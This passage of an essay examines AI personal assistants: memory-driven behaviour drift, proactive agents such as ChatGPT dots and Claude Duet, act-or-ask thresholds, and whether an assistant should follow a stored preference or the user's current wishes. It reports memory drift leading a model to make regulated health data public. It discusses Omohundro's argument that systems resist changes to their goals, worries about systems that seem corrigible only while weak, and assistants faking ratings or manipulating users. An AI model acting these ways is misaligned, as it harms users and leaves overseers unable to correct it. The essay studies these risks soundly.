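To find out whether real tools have settings like these, Dabas and colleagues used a language model to scan the descriptions of 6,062 tools on 288 servers in a public registry. It flagged 608 (10%). They then tried to induce drift in a sample of copied tool descriptions, and succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others. If those rates held for the whole registry, about 14% of its tools would be vulnerable to memories written to cause drift, though this estimate is rough because it relies on three successes among the unflagged tools. In one case, memories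 of a relaxed attitude to risk led GPT-5.2 to make a software project containing regulated health data public instead of private when creating it. In another, memories of thrifty habits lowered the priority of work on fraud. The experiments used a test environment, not live systems.

#### What happens inside the model

Dabas and colleagues studied one open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to see why. They wrote out each tool call up to the setting in question, so that the model's next word would determine its value, and recorded the model's internal activations at that point. They did this once with an instruction to be, for example, impatient in every decision, and once with the opposite instruction. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction inside the model that corresponds to acting impatiently.

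Even without any instruction, biased memories pushed the activations in the same direction, and further than neutral memories did. The researchers then pushed the activations the other way in 66 cases where memory had led the model to choose the wrong setting, and the model returned to the right value in 49 (74%). This shows that the direction affects the choice and isn't only correlated with it. The researchers conclude that the model treats a personal preference from elsewhere as a general instruction about how to behave.

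The model also gave more attention to the memories and less to the request and the tool description. Memories that shared words with the setting received the most attention, and replacing those words with synonyms reduced the excess drift from 0.33 to 0.24. Other models may work differently internally.

If the conclusion holds more widely, a remark Ana makes about novels could influence work she never connected with it. The remark would then act more like a character trait than an instruction, but a trait that Ana didn't choose for the assistant and would probably object to if she saw it.

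### What would fix it

With an editable summary, Ana can delete "refuses to fly" or add that her knee is better. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT users can mark an entry with "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again". A correction is an explicit instruction, so the software should protect it from the next automatic rewrite. But Ana has to open the page and notice the problem, and she has nothing to correct in an accurate entry such as "dislikes waiting". "Don't mention this again" is also ambiguous, because an assistant can stop mentioning a preference and still act on it.

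A record of what influenced each answer would address misuse more directly. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes a feature called memory sources, which shows what information personalised a reply and lets the user edit or delete that information. This works well in a conversation, because Ana is already reading the reply. It would help less with tool calls, since people rarely inspect the settings their agents choose, and some of those choices are hard to undo.

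Scope labels would mark where a preference applies, for instance "train: Barcelona trips only". But in Dabas and colleagues' main test, every memory stated its private context in full and the models misapplied it anyway, so a label that the model only reads may not be enough. The software around the model could enforce the label, for example by withholding travel preferences during a database task. Lam and colleagues propose a similar filter that would hide entries from the model when a given user or agent has no permission to read them. But strict labels would also block useful inferences from one part of a person's life to another.

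Expiry dates work well for trips and badly for tastes. Lam and colleagues suggest a gradual version, in which the weight of a memory decays with the time Δτ since the system last used it:

$$w = e^{-(\Delta\tau/\eta)^{\kappa}}$$

The constant η sets how long a memory lasts, and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 90 days and κ at 1, a memory unused for a year has a weight of about 0.02, and the system would probably discard it. Each use restarts the count, so Ana's outdated preference for trains, which the assistant consults for every booking, would never expire, while a shellfish allergy that last came up two years ago would disappear. Counting from the last time Ana confirmed a preference would let the train preference expire, and allergies should probably not expire at all.

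Relevance filters, which use a separate model to decide which memories the main model sees, removed every biased memory from the 105 scenarios. Those scenarios separated private life from work cleanly, so Dabas and colleagues also tried 50 harder cases. In one, a memory that the user follows the ethics of Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his arguments against eating animals, was relevant to planning meals. On these 50 cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. The filter was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better. Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 for neutral memories.

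Lam and colleagues also propose a write check, which rejects a new entry if it contradicts facts that the system protects. The check would stop an invented fact from replacing a true one, but it could also reject Ana's genuine change of mind. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that telling drift from a real update is an unsolved problem. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that these works focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing, repairing or discarding it.

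The simplest improvement may be to keep Ana's own sentence, with its date, next to the software's summary. "I'd rather take the train to Barcelona while my knee is healing" applies only to Barcelona and only until her knee heals, so anyone who compared it with "refuses to fly" would see that the summary is wrong. The assistant would still have to learn from Ana whether her knee has healed, which raises the question of when it should stop and ask her.

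## What may an assistant do when nobody has asked it to act?

In September, a meeting in Barcelona appears in Ana's calendar. Her assistant has a note from April that she wanted to travel by train while her knee was healing, and no later note about the knee. It could buy a train ticket, ask her, or wait until she mentions the trip. An assistant that starts work or contacts the user without a request is called a *proactive assistant*, and a company that sells one has to decide when it should act, ask, or wait.

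### What the products do

ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in 2025, only gave users things to read, so a wrong guess did little harm. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo explained that once a day Pulse used a person's chats, feedback and connected apps, such as Gmail and Google Calendar, to produce a few updates, which might include a follow-up on a project or a reminder of an appointment.

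OpenAI is retiring Pulse. According to its help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, the company learned that proactive features are most useful when they are personalised, lead to action and let the user steer. It is moving the daily briefing to scheduled tasks. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the user types something like "Let me know when my package is delivered" and ChatGPT watches for it. A scheduled task is a standing rule, so it is explicit direction, and the user now chooses the subject instead of the software.

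OpenAI's newer agents, called dots, rely more on guessing. They launched on 29 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. Dots also draw on past ChatGPT conversations to remember preferences, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*.

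A dot with no assigned task does what OpenAI calls proactive research in the user's connected apps. The Indian Express reports that this mode is read-only, so the dot can't send messages, change anything in an app, or control a browser or computer on its own. Ana's dot could find the Barcelona meeting and her old bookings, but it couldn't buy a ticket. It could still contact her, though. Since late October, some American subscribers have been able to exchange texts with their dots. A dot may text first, but only to its own user.

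When a dot pays through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card before authorising the purchase with her face or fingerprint. For connected apps, ChatGPT has several permission levels. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists "Always ask", under which ChatGPT asks even before reading, and "Allow read actions", under which it reads without asking. The default, according to the release notes, is a third setting, "Allow low-risk actions".

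Anthropic announced its own proactive agent, Claude Duet, on 21 October as a preview for a limited number of American subscribers. Duet sends a briefing each morning. According to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, it then checks the user's accounts every few hours, because checking constantly would use up their plan's allowance. Users will be able to set how often it messages them and on which topics.

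NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?* reports that Duet waits for approval before it sends a message, pays, signs a document or deletes a file. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) gives a slightly narrower rule, in which only potentially sensitive messages need approval. The approval request shows the action, its destination and its content. Software outside the model displays the request, so a hostile web page that Duet reads can't answer it for the user. A separate automated check tests whether each action matches what the user intended, much as auto mode's classifier does in Claude Code.

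| | Dots | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Connected apps and past ChatGPT conversations | Connected apps, memory and past conversations |
| Starts unprompted | Read-only research, suggestions and texts to the user | A morning briefing, checks every few hours, and messages to the user |
| Needs approval | Each purchase through Wallet, and other actions according to the user's settings | Sensitive messages, payments, signatures and deletions |
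| Off limits | During unprompted research, any message to others or change to an app | Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, and entering other people's accounts, even with approval |

Duet also has instructions never to share passwords, full card numbers or government identity numbers, even if the user asks. It needs the user's approval for every payment and new account, including those that arise from a background routine. Ana therefore couldn't have Duet buy her train tickets while she slept, even if she was sure she wanted them. A dot that pays through Wallet would also have to wait for her approval.

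Meta's agent, Muse, reached the market before either of them. Like Duet, it runs on a remote virtual machine. The market research firm Sensor Tower put its downloads at about 2.8 million in the first two weeks. Punto Informatico's *Claude Duet* says that Meta broke its promise to prevent leaks of sensitive data and unauthorised access to personal information. The article gives no details, so it is weak evidence of how Muse behaves.

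Anthropic has admitted that Duet can misunderstand a conversation or misjudge how urgent something is. CNA also reports that Duet is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets. Misjudging urgency matters more in a proactive assistant than in an ordinary chatbot, because the user may never look at what the assistant decided could wait.

### When acting beats asking

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, treats unprompted help as a decision under uncertainty. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step. The paper describes a program called LookOut, which read the email a person had open and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut could set up the appointment, ask whether she wanted help, or do nothing.

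A simplified version of his calculation needs four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that Ana wants the booking. A wanted booking gains her *G*, an unwanted one loses her *L*, and a question costs her *c* in time and attention. If doing nothing is worth zero, and if Ana always answers correctly, the other two options are worth:

$$\text{act: } pG-(1-p)L \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } pG-c$$

Ana gets the booking either way when she wants it, so *G* drops out when we compare the two:

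$$pG-(1-p)L > pG-c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1-\frac{c}{L}$$

The right-hand side is the *act-or-ask threshold*, the confidence above which acting without asking has a higher expected value than asking first. Asking has a higher expected value than doing nothing when *p* is above *c*/*G*.

Suppose a wanted booking saves Ana €20 worth of time, an unwanted one costs her €100, and a question costs her €2 worth of attention. The assistant should then book without asking if the probability that she wants the booking is above 0.98, ask her if it is between 0.10 and 0.98, and otherwise do nothing.

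| Probability that Ana wants the booking | Value of acting | Value of asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −€94 | −€1 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | −€40 | €8 | Ask |
| 0.90 | €8 | €16 | Ask |
| 0.99 | €18.80 | €17.80 | Act |

At a probability of 0.90, acting would still leave Ana better off than doing nothing, but asking is worth twice as much as acting. An engineer who compared acting only with doing nothing would set the threshold at *L*/(*G* + *L*), or 0.83, and the assistant would often buy tickets when it should have asked.

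Waiting for an answer can also cost money. If the fare will rise while Ana is asleep, so that a booking made in the morning is worth *D* less to her, acting is better than asking when the probability that she wants the booking is above (*L* − *c*)/(*L* + *D*). A €10 rise lowers this threshold from 0.98 to 0.89. Acting too early can also be a problem, so Horvitz studied how long people took to read messages of different lengths to help LookOut avoid interrupting someone who hadn't finished.

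### If the action can be undone

A refund makes an unwanted booking cheaper, so the assistant can act with less confidence. The confidence at which it should start asking depends only on *c* and *G*, so it stays at 0.10 as long as asking is the best option at some level of confidence.

| Ticket | Loss if unwanted | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable | €100 | 0.10 and 0.98 | 0.98 |
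| €10 to cancel | €10 | 0.10 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
| €5 to cancel | €5 | 0.10 and 0.60 | 0.60 |
| €2 worth of effort to cancel | €2 | Never | 0.09 |

In the last row, cancelling is no more trouble than answering a question, so asking first no longer has an advantage. The assistant can sometimes make its action easier to undo by holding a seat without paying, buying the flexible fare, or leaving an email in the drafts folder.

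These lower thresholds assume that Ana notices the mistake. If she notices nine times in ten and pays €5 to cancel, but loses the full €100 the tenth time, the average loss is €14.50 and the threshold is 0.86, well above the 0.60 in the table. An owner is least likely to notice mistakes that her assistant makes while she is away. So an undo option is worth little unless the assistant tells her what it did, and reading that message takes some of the attention that acting unprompted was supposed to save.

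Duet's approval list fits this reasoning fairly well. Ana can't take back an email that a client has read, and recovering a payment or a deleted file may be hard. Dots' unprompted research leaves nothing to undo in her accounts, because it only reads them, although it exposes more of her life to the system.

### Where the probability comes from

The calculation works only if the assistant's estimate of *p* is right. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that Ana wants a booking of a kind she in fact wants 90% of the time. It will act, which is worth €8 on average, when asking would have been worth €16.

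Checking a claim of 98% confidence takes a long record. An assistant that was right 98% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of making 150 bookings in a row that Ana wanted, so a run that long would only just show that her assistant does better than 98%. At two trips a month, 150 bookings take more than six years, and her tastes would probably change in that time. Personalised reward models pick the answer a person preferred about two-thirds of the time, so there is little reason to trust a figure like 0.98 for a single customer.

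Ana can raise *p* much faster by giving a standing rule for Barcelona meetings. Only unusual circumstances, such as a strike or a tripled fare, then remain uncertain. OpenAI's release notes describe a feature for this kind of instruction, in which the user describes a task beforehand and a change in a connected app, such as a new message in a channel, starts it.

Horvitz's calculation also leaves out Ana's right to decide, which she keeps even when the assistant guesses correctly what she wants. An engineer could represent that right by increasing *L*, so that an unauthorised purchase counts as a loss even when Ana likes the ticket. But somebody has to choose the size of the increase, and if the vendor does, the vendor decides how much Ana's right counts.

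### How carefully people read approval requests

The formula for asking assumes that Ana reads every request and rejects the bad ones. Anthropic's Claude Code figures make that doubtful. Users approved 93% of requests, and paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, or about 5% after fifty requests.

Older research on phones and browsers has mostly found the same. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation. In both groups, 17% of people paid attention to the list, and only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

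Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, examined more than 25 million security warnings in two browsers and found that people often heeded them. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through about a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's security certificate, but 70% of Chrome's. Some of those clicks were sensible, since certificate warnings are often false alarms, but the difference between browsers suggests that a warning's design and frequency affect whether people heed it.

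To include inattention in the calculation, let *d* be the share of unwanted actions that Ana catches when the assistant asks. The value of asking becomes:

$$pG-(1-p)(1-d)L-c$$

Asking now beats acting below 1 − *c*/(*dL*), and it beats doing nothing above (*c* + (1 − *d*)*L*)/(*G* + (1 − *d*)*L*). With the same euro amounts as before, the range in which the assistant should ask shrinks quickly:

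| Share of unwanted bookings that Ana catches | Ask between |
|---|---|
| All | 0.10 and 0.98 |
| Half | 0.74 and 0.96 |
| 13.6% | 0.83 and 0.85 |
| 5% | Never |

With these amounts, asking is never worthwhile if Ana catches fewer than 12% of the bad requests. The assistant should then buy the ticket if *p* is above 0.83 and otherwise leave the trip alone. At *p* = 0.5, asking is worth €8 if Ana reads carefully and −€35 if she catches only 13.6% of bad requests, because she will usually approve a ticket she doesn't want. The amounts are invented, and the 13.6% comes from testers with nothing of their own at stake. But whatever the amounts, a request that nobody reads gives no more protection than acting without one.

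Careless reading of requests may also explain why Anthropic bars some actions outright. If people always read requests properly, letting Duet ask before a bank transfer would at worst lead to the occasional useless question. But if a wrong transfer loses €10,000 and Ana catches 13.6% of the bad ones, the assistant should not even ask unless it is at least 99.8% sure that she wants the transfer. Few estimates can support that much confidence, particularly when a fraudster may have written the email that prompted the transfer. A flat ban is simpler, and its only drawback is that Ana has to make her own transfers.

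The number of requests also affects *d*. At *p* = 0.10, the assistant would break even sending nine useless questions for every useful one, and Ana would soon stop reading them. The €2 price of a question leaves out this effect on later requests, so the true cost is higher and the assistant should ask less often than the simple rule recommends. Anthropic gives a similar reason for limiting Duet's requests, warning that too many "teach people to tap through them".

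Companies have tried several ways to ask users for approval less often while making each approval more meaningful. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's Chrome extension has since November 2025 let a user approve a plan once, after which Claude carries out its steps without asking again. This works well if the plan mentions everything the user would object to. The fingerprint or face check in ChatGPT Wallet adds a little effort just before money leaves the account. A user can still scan her face without reading the total, but the check at least distinguishes purchases from routine requests.

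Many people prefer an assistant that asks permission less often. In September OpenAI changed the default for new connections to Health, the part of ChatGPT that holds a user's medical and fitness data. ChatGPT can now use that data whenever it is relevant without asking first, unless the user has set stricter permissions or the action is sensitive, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI made the change because more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this setting. That is decent evidence of what most of them want, but the default also applies to people who never open the settings page, and up to 30% of earlier users had kept the permission requests.

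### Measuring unprompted help

Tests of proactive assistants usually count how often people accept what the assistant proposes. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, had annotators accept or reject proposals based on records of real computer use, and trained a model to imitate the annotators' judgements. They used this model to score others on ProactiveBench, a dataset of 6,790 events. Their best model had an F1 score of 66.5%, which is the harmonic mean of the share of proposals that were welcome and the share of welcome opportunities that the model took up. With that score, half the proposals could be unwelcome, so it would support letting such an assistant make suggestions but not buy tickets.

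F1 also weights an unwelcome proposal and a missed opportunity equally, but they don't cost Ana the same amount. If the assistant only asks, an unwelcome proposal costs her €2 and a missed opportunity costs her €18, the €20 gain minus the €2 cost of the question. If it acts without asking, an unwelcome booking costs €100 and a missed one €20. A model tuned for the best F1 would therefore suggest too little and, if allowed to act, book too much.

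Acceptance is also a weak sign that the help was worth having. Ana might accept a cheap hotel offer for a trip she shouldn't take, or turn down a useful reminder because it arrived during a meeting. OpenAI cites "strong engagement" with tasks inside Pulse as evidence that people value a place for proactive work, but people also engage with things that waste their time. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for ChatGPT at OpenAI, saying he was seeing many more positive comments about dots' proactivity after a series of improvements, though he gave no figures. Anthropic says it is still testing Duet's judgement about when to message people.

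Missed opportunities are the hardest to count because users don't complain about messages they never received. A company could measure them by randomly withholding some of the messages its assistant would have sent, and later asking users who did and didn't receive them whether they had missed anything important. It would have to keep sending urgent messages, so the test would not cover the cases where the answer matters most.

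### Saving attention and directing it

The argument for proactive assistants is that asking for help takes work. Simo points out that a chatbot user has to know what the system can do and then give it specific instructions. The best human assistants anticipate what their employers need, but until now only wealthy people could afford one. She says the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. In CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly says users can delegate to a dot as they would to a chief of staff.

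In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. She couldn't have asked for this because she didn't know the price had fallen. Nearly everyone wants $300 back, so the dot barely needs a model of her in particular. Answering the dot's question takes her seconds, and if she ignores it she is no worse off.

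The argument is weaker when the assistant chooses among things that people value differently. Simo says Pulse had found her new treatments for a health condition, painting techniques and weekend events for her family. She may have welcomed each of these, but Pulse had chosen which subjects deserved her attention that morning. Anthropic promotes Duet on the same ability, describing it as smart enough to know what to prioritise and which tasks need the user's attention, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

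Suppose Ana's morning briefing lists five items out of sixty emails. She can approve or refuse each of the five, but the assistant has already decided that the other fifty-five can wait. In the threshold calculation, those fifty-five fall in the lowest region, where the assistant does nothing. If it wrongly values a message from an old friend at €1 when a question costs €2, then *c*/*G* is 2 and no level of confidence will make it mention the message. Ana won't correct the estimate, because she won't know the assistant made it.

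Defenders can reply that something always directs a busy person's attention. An inbox sorted by time favours whoever wrote last, and a human secretary decides which calls to put through. Ana can still open her inbox, and Duet's users will be able to choose topics. This is a fair answer as long as Ana checks her inbox now and then. But a secretary works for one employer and can explain why a call didn't go through. A vendor's model makes the same kind of decision for many people, and the vendor may have its own reasons for what it puts first.

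In October, OpenAI began testing a feature that predicts the instructions themselves. In Codex, its programming agent, a suggested next message may appear in the box where the user would type. She presses Tab to accept it and can edit it before sending. OpenAI turned the suggestions on by default for users in the test. If she sends one unchanged, the record will show an explicit direction from her, although the model wrote it. She did choose to send it, and it may be just what she was about to type. But a later system that learns from her messages might count those words as evidence of what she wants, unless someone has recorded that the model wrote them.

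Ana can keep more of the choice by naming subjects that the assistant must always raise, such as anything from her family or her doctor. She can also ask it for a weekly list of what it read and left out. The activity view that OpenAI is adding for dots would cover part of this, since it shows what a dot is working on, what it is watching and what it has finished, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. A list of what the assistant left out would be longer, and reading it would take up some of the time the assistant was meant to save her.

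## Should a system follow its stored copy or the person's current wishes?

When the September meeting in Barcelona appears in Ana's calendar, her assistant's latest information about how she likes to travel is the April note about trains. An engineer can design the assistant either to follow the April preference whatever has happened since, or to aim at what Ana wants in September and treat the note as evidence about that.

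A utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much a person wants it, makes the difference exact. Let $U_t$ be Ana's utility function at time *t*, and let $\hat U_0$ be the assistant's April estimate of it. An assistant that follows its stored copy takes the action *a* with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat U_0(o)\mid a\big]$$

where *o* is the outcome. An assistant that follows her current wishes takes the action with the highest value of

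$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_t(o)\mid a, D_t\big]$$

where $D_t$ is everything it has observed up to time *t*, including the April note. Both assistants keep learning about the world, so both will notice that the 6.30 train is cancelled. Only the second keeps learning about Ana.

### The same bookings until something changes

While Ana's knee is healing, both assistants buy the same train tickets, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. They behave differently once she changes her mind or the record turns out to be wrong.

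| Situation | Follows the stored copy | Follows current wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana still prefers the train | Buys a train ticket | Buys a train ticket, or asks if it is unsure |
| She would rather fly but hasn't mentioned it | Buys a train ticket | Has become less sure since April, so it looks for evidence or asks |
| The software shortened her remark to "refuses to fly", and she is going to Lisbon | Looks for a train to Lisbon | Checks her original sentence, which covered only Barcelona |
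| She says "I'd rather fly now" | Buys a train ticket, unless the copy also gives weight to obeying her | Buys a flight |
| She starts to delete the note | Scores the deletion as a loss | Treats the deletion as evidence of what she wants |

Most assistants on sale mix the two designs. They act on a note until the user corrects it, then rewrite it. Ana's assistant would therefore handle the last two rows well and the second row badly.

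The last row matters most for more capable systems. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any system would protect its utility function from modification, because a system with a different function would do less to satisfy the current one. A plan in which Ana deletes the April note scores badly under that note because it leads to fewer train trips. A travel assistant is unlikely to resist the deletion, but a much more capable system with the same design would have a reason to.

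Paul Christiano, who proposed the approval-directed agent, replied to Omohundro's argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls a system corrigible if, among other things, it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control. He says the argument doesn't apply to an agent that follows a person's present short-term preferences, because those include preferences about the agent itself. If the person presses the off button, the agent switches off because the person wants it off.

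Christiano also expects such an agent to keep working when it is somewhat wrong about what the person wants. An assistant with only a rough idea of Ana's tastes can still predict that she would want it to have a better one, so it has a reason to ask. But an assistant that pursues a slightly mistaken version of her long-term values, and cooperates with her only because that serves those values, becomes her adversary when its version conflicts with hers. He compares the first case to walking along the bottom of a ravine and the second to walking on a balance beam.

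The argument depends on the agent predicting correctly that Ana wants to be able to correct it. Christiano thinks this is an easy prediction, and that a smarter agent would make it more reliably. But he sets aside the question of whether a learned predictor would stay accurate in situations unlike its training, and he concedes that learned corrigibility does not protect against that kind of failure. He also reports a worry he attributes to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a system could seem corrigible while it is weak and behave very differently once it is much more capable. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training a model to aim only at being responsive to human guidance, so that it has no other goal for the guidance to threaten.

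### Which wishes count as current?

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano distinguishes systems that learn a person's immediate goals from systems that learn her long-term ones. A narrow system might learn that Ana is trying to arrange a meeting for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious system learns what she wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. The ambitious system is the extreme case of relying on a stored copy, since it could keep working when Ana could no longer be consulted.

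Christiano admits in *Act based agents* that a system using narrow learning has only as much foresight as its user. If Ana never considers a video link, an assistant that sticks to what she is trying to do now will book the trip. He hopes such systems will help people become wiser, and doesn't think anyone needs a plan for what comes long after that.

Even a wish about tonight's booking can be quick or considered. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, a short forum comment, explains Christiano's target as what a person would want to happen soon if she had a long time to think about it. It compares this to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that makes a first guess at the best chess move and finds a better one after a long search. Ana might pick the dawn flight at once but choose the train after an hour's thought. If she doesn't spend that hour, the assistant has to predict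 what she would have chosen.

### Pointing at something nobody can observe

Ana's current wishes never appear directly in the assistant's data. It receives her messages, clicks and silences, and its designers have to make it aim at the wishes behind them. The researcher Abram Demski called this the problem of finding a stable pointer to value, in a post that MIRI's *Embedded Agency* dates to 2017. His sequel, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), compares three designs, which would work like this for Ana:

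1. The assistant predicts the rating she will give each trip and tries to make it as high as possible. The easiest way to do that may be to enter the ratings itself.
2. The assistant scores plans with the utility function it has now. Entering false ratings then earns nothing, because a false rating doesn't get Ana to Barcelona. But somebody still has to define how much she likes a plan, and if the definition depends on her reactions, the assistant may gain by manipulating her.
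3. The assistant is approval-directed, so a plan to wear Ana down until she loves trains has to pass the Ana who hasn't been worn down yet, and she would refuse it.

The third design is closest to following her current wishes, but nobody can build it literally. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) defends Christiano's idea but rejects IDA, the training scheme he proposed for it. The post estimates that the agent would need billions or trillions of judgements on its plans. A learned substitute therefore has to stand in for the person, and the post leaves open what happens when the two disagree.

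An assistant designed to follow a person's current wishes would still consult a stored model of that person thousands of times for each time it asked them directly. This makes it more like an assistant that follows a stored copy than the formulas for the two designs would lead a reader to expect. The difference is that when the first assistant does ask, the person's answer overrides the model and changes it.

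The post offers an analogy from human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise with a lie, but he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan, so he drops it. A commenter objected that nothing corrects the imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. Alex may never meet Hugh, but an assistant can message Ana, so it could regularly check a sample of its predictions against her answers.

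More training examples won't necessarily make the assistant aim at the right thing. Demski imagines teaching a system to build bridges from situations that people have labelled as bridge-building or not. The idea "whatever people labelled as bridge-building" will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended idea. No further example can rule it out, because that example would have to be labelled both ways. Similarly, "trips she marked as good" will always fit Ana's ratings at least as well as "trips she wanted", and it also fits the trip she marked by mistake.

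Demski suggests having people judge the system's own hypotheses, for instance by classifying invented cases in which nobody is labelling anything. The assistant might ask, "If you could never rate this trip, would you still want the aisle seat?" The system would have to explain its hypotheses in terms people understand, which he regards as a large problem in itself.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a problem that would remain even with perfect ratings. People mostly care about things they infer but never perceive. Wentworth wants strangers to be happy, not just to look happy, and he will never find out whether most of them are. Suppose Ana wants hotels that treat their cleaners well. She can't see whether they do, so she picks hotels that look decent, and an assistant that learned from her reactions might choose hotels that keep complaints out of the news. Asking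 her to approve each booking doesn't help much, because she knows no more about the cleaners when she approves a hotel than when she rates it.

Some things people want may not exist. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If Ana wants a lucky seat, an assistant that reasons with her picture of the world will expect the seat to bring luck, while one that reasons with a better picture will find nothing in it that matches "lucky". Trains, seats and arrival times appear in both pictures, so most of her travel wishes still make sense in the better one. Wentworth grants that many ordinary concepts, such as "tree", pick out real patterns that a very different mind would also recognise.

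These difficulties also count against the stored copy, because the assistant estimated it from the same messages and clicks. The copy's advantage over a wish is that it stays fixed, and an engineer can print it, test it, and show Ana what the assistant is acting on.

### How quickly a record ages

The cost of following a copy depends on how fast it goes out of date. Suppose that Ana's preference for trains changes at a steady rate λ, that any change makes the record wrong, and that she doesn't change back. If the record was right with probability $C_0$ when the software wrote it, the probability that it is still right after *t* months is

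$$C(t) = C_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

In the earlier example of a non-refundable ticket, the act-or-ask threshold was 0.98. If a record was certainly correct when written and the person's wishes change at a rate of 10% a month (λ = 0.1), the probability that it is still correct after *t* months is $e^{-0.1t}$. This falls to 0.98 at *t* = 0.202 months, or about six days. After a month the probability is 0.90, and by September, five months after the April note, it is 0.61.

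Stable preferences and cheap cancellation both lengthen the time that a system with a perfect record can justifiably act without asking. The table shows this time for the ticket prices used earlier.

| Monthly rate of change | Non-refundable (0.98) | €10 to cancel (0.80) | €5 to cancel (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 days | 2.2 months | 5.1 months |
| 1% | 2 months | 1.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.1% | 1.7 years | 19 years | 43 years |

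A preference for aisle seats might belong in the second row and a shellfish allergy in the third. But few records are certain to be right when they are first written. A record that starts with a 0.95 chance of being right is never reliable enough to justify buying the non-refundable ticket. At the 10% rate, it justifies buying the ticket with a €10 cancellation fee only for the first 1.7 months.

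Each time Ana confirms the preference, the time since her last confirmation resets to zero. If she travels twice a month, an assistant using the 0.98 threshold would have to ask about trains before every trip at the 10% rate, but only about every two months at the 1% rate. Her silence can also be evidence that the preference still holds. After three months at the 10% rate, the record has a 0.74 chance of being right. Suppose the assistant then buys a train ticket, and Ana sees it and doesn't object. If she would have objected 70% of the time had she changed her mind, and never if she hadn't, the probability rises to about 0.90. If she never looked at the ticket, her silence provides no evidence.

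A steady rate of change is a simplification, since preferences often change because something happened. Ana's knee would probably heal over a few months, so the April note was much safer to rely on in its first two weeks than in its fourth month. Her reason for wanting the train is a better guide to when to check again than any average rate.

An assistant that follows a person's current wishes can still fail to account for how those wishes will change. In April Ana wants trains, and she is considering a €300 rail pass that saves her €35 in each month she uses it. If she keeps her preference all year, the pass saves €420. At the 10% rate, she can expect to keep wanting trains for only about seven of the twelve months, so the expected saving is €245 and the pass loses money. An assistant that judged the purchase only by her April preferences would buy it under either design. The philosopher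 Simon Goldstein, building on work by Richard Pettigrew, proposes a middle course in which an agent tries to satisfy its present and future utility functions together and can change from one to another. Such an agent might turn down the pass because Ana will prefer to fly in November. It would need a forecast of her future tastes, which is harder to get than a record of her past ones.

### When an earlier wish should win

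Coerced, badly informed or impulsive wishes seem to be reasons to follow the stored copy, but an assistant that aims at the person's current wishes can handle the first two. If a thief makes Ana tell her assistant to transfer money, the assistant should refuse, and one that aims at her current wishes would, because what she says under threat is poor evidence of what she wants. If she asks for the 6.30 train because she hasn't heard about the strike, the assistant can tell her.

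Impulses are harder, because the wish is real while it lasts. People who expect an impulse sometimes arrange in advance for others to overrule them. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders to untie him while the sirens sang, so such an arrangement is often called a Ulysses contract.

Psychiatry has a formal way to let a person's earlier wishes override her current ones, called a self-binding directive. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) explains that people with bipolar disorder may spend recklessly during manic episodes, but the law usually allows compulsory treatment only when there is a risk of significant harm to health. By then much of the financial and social damage has happened. With a self-binding directive, a person who is well can ask for involuntary admission if, for example, her partner or a friend notices behaviour she described beforehand. She can also list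 the treatments she accepts and refuses. Healio's *Most patients with bipolar disorder support self-binding involuntary treatment directives* (2021) reports a study in which most patients endorsed the directives, on the grounds that illness impaired their decisions.

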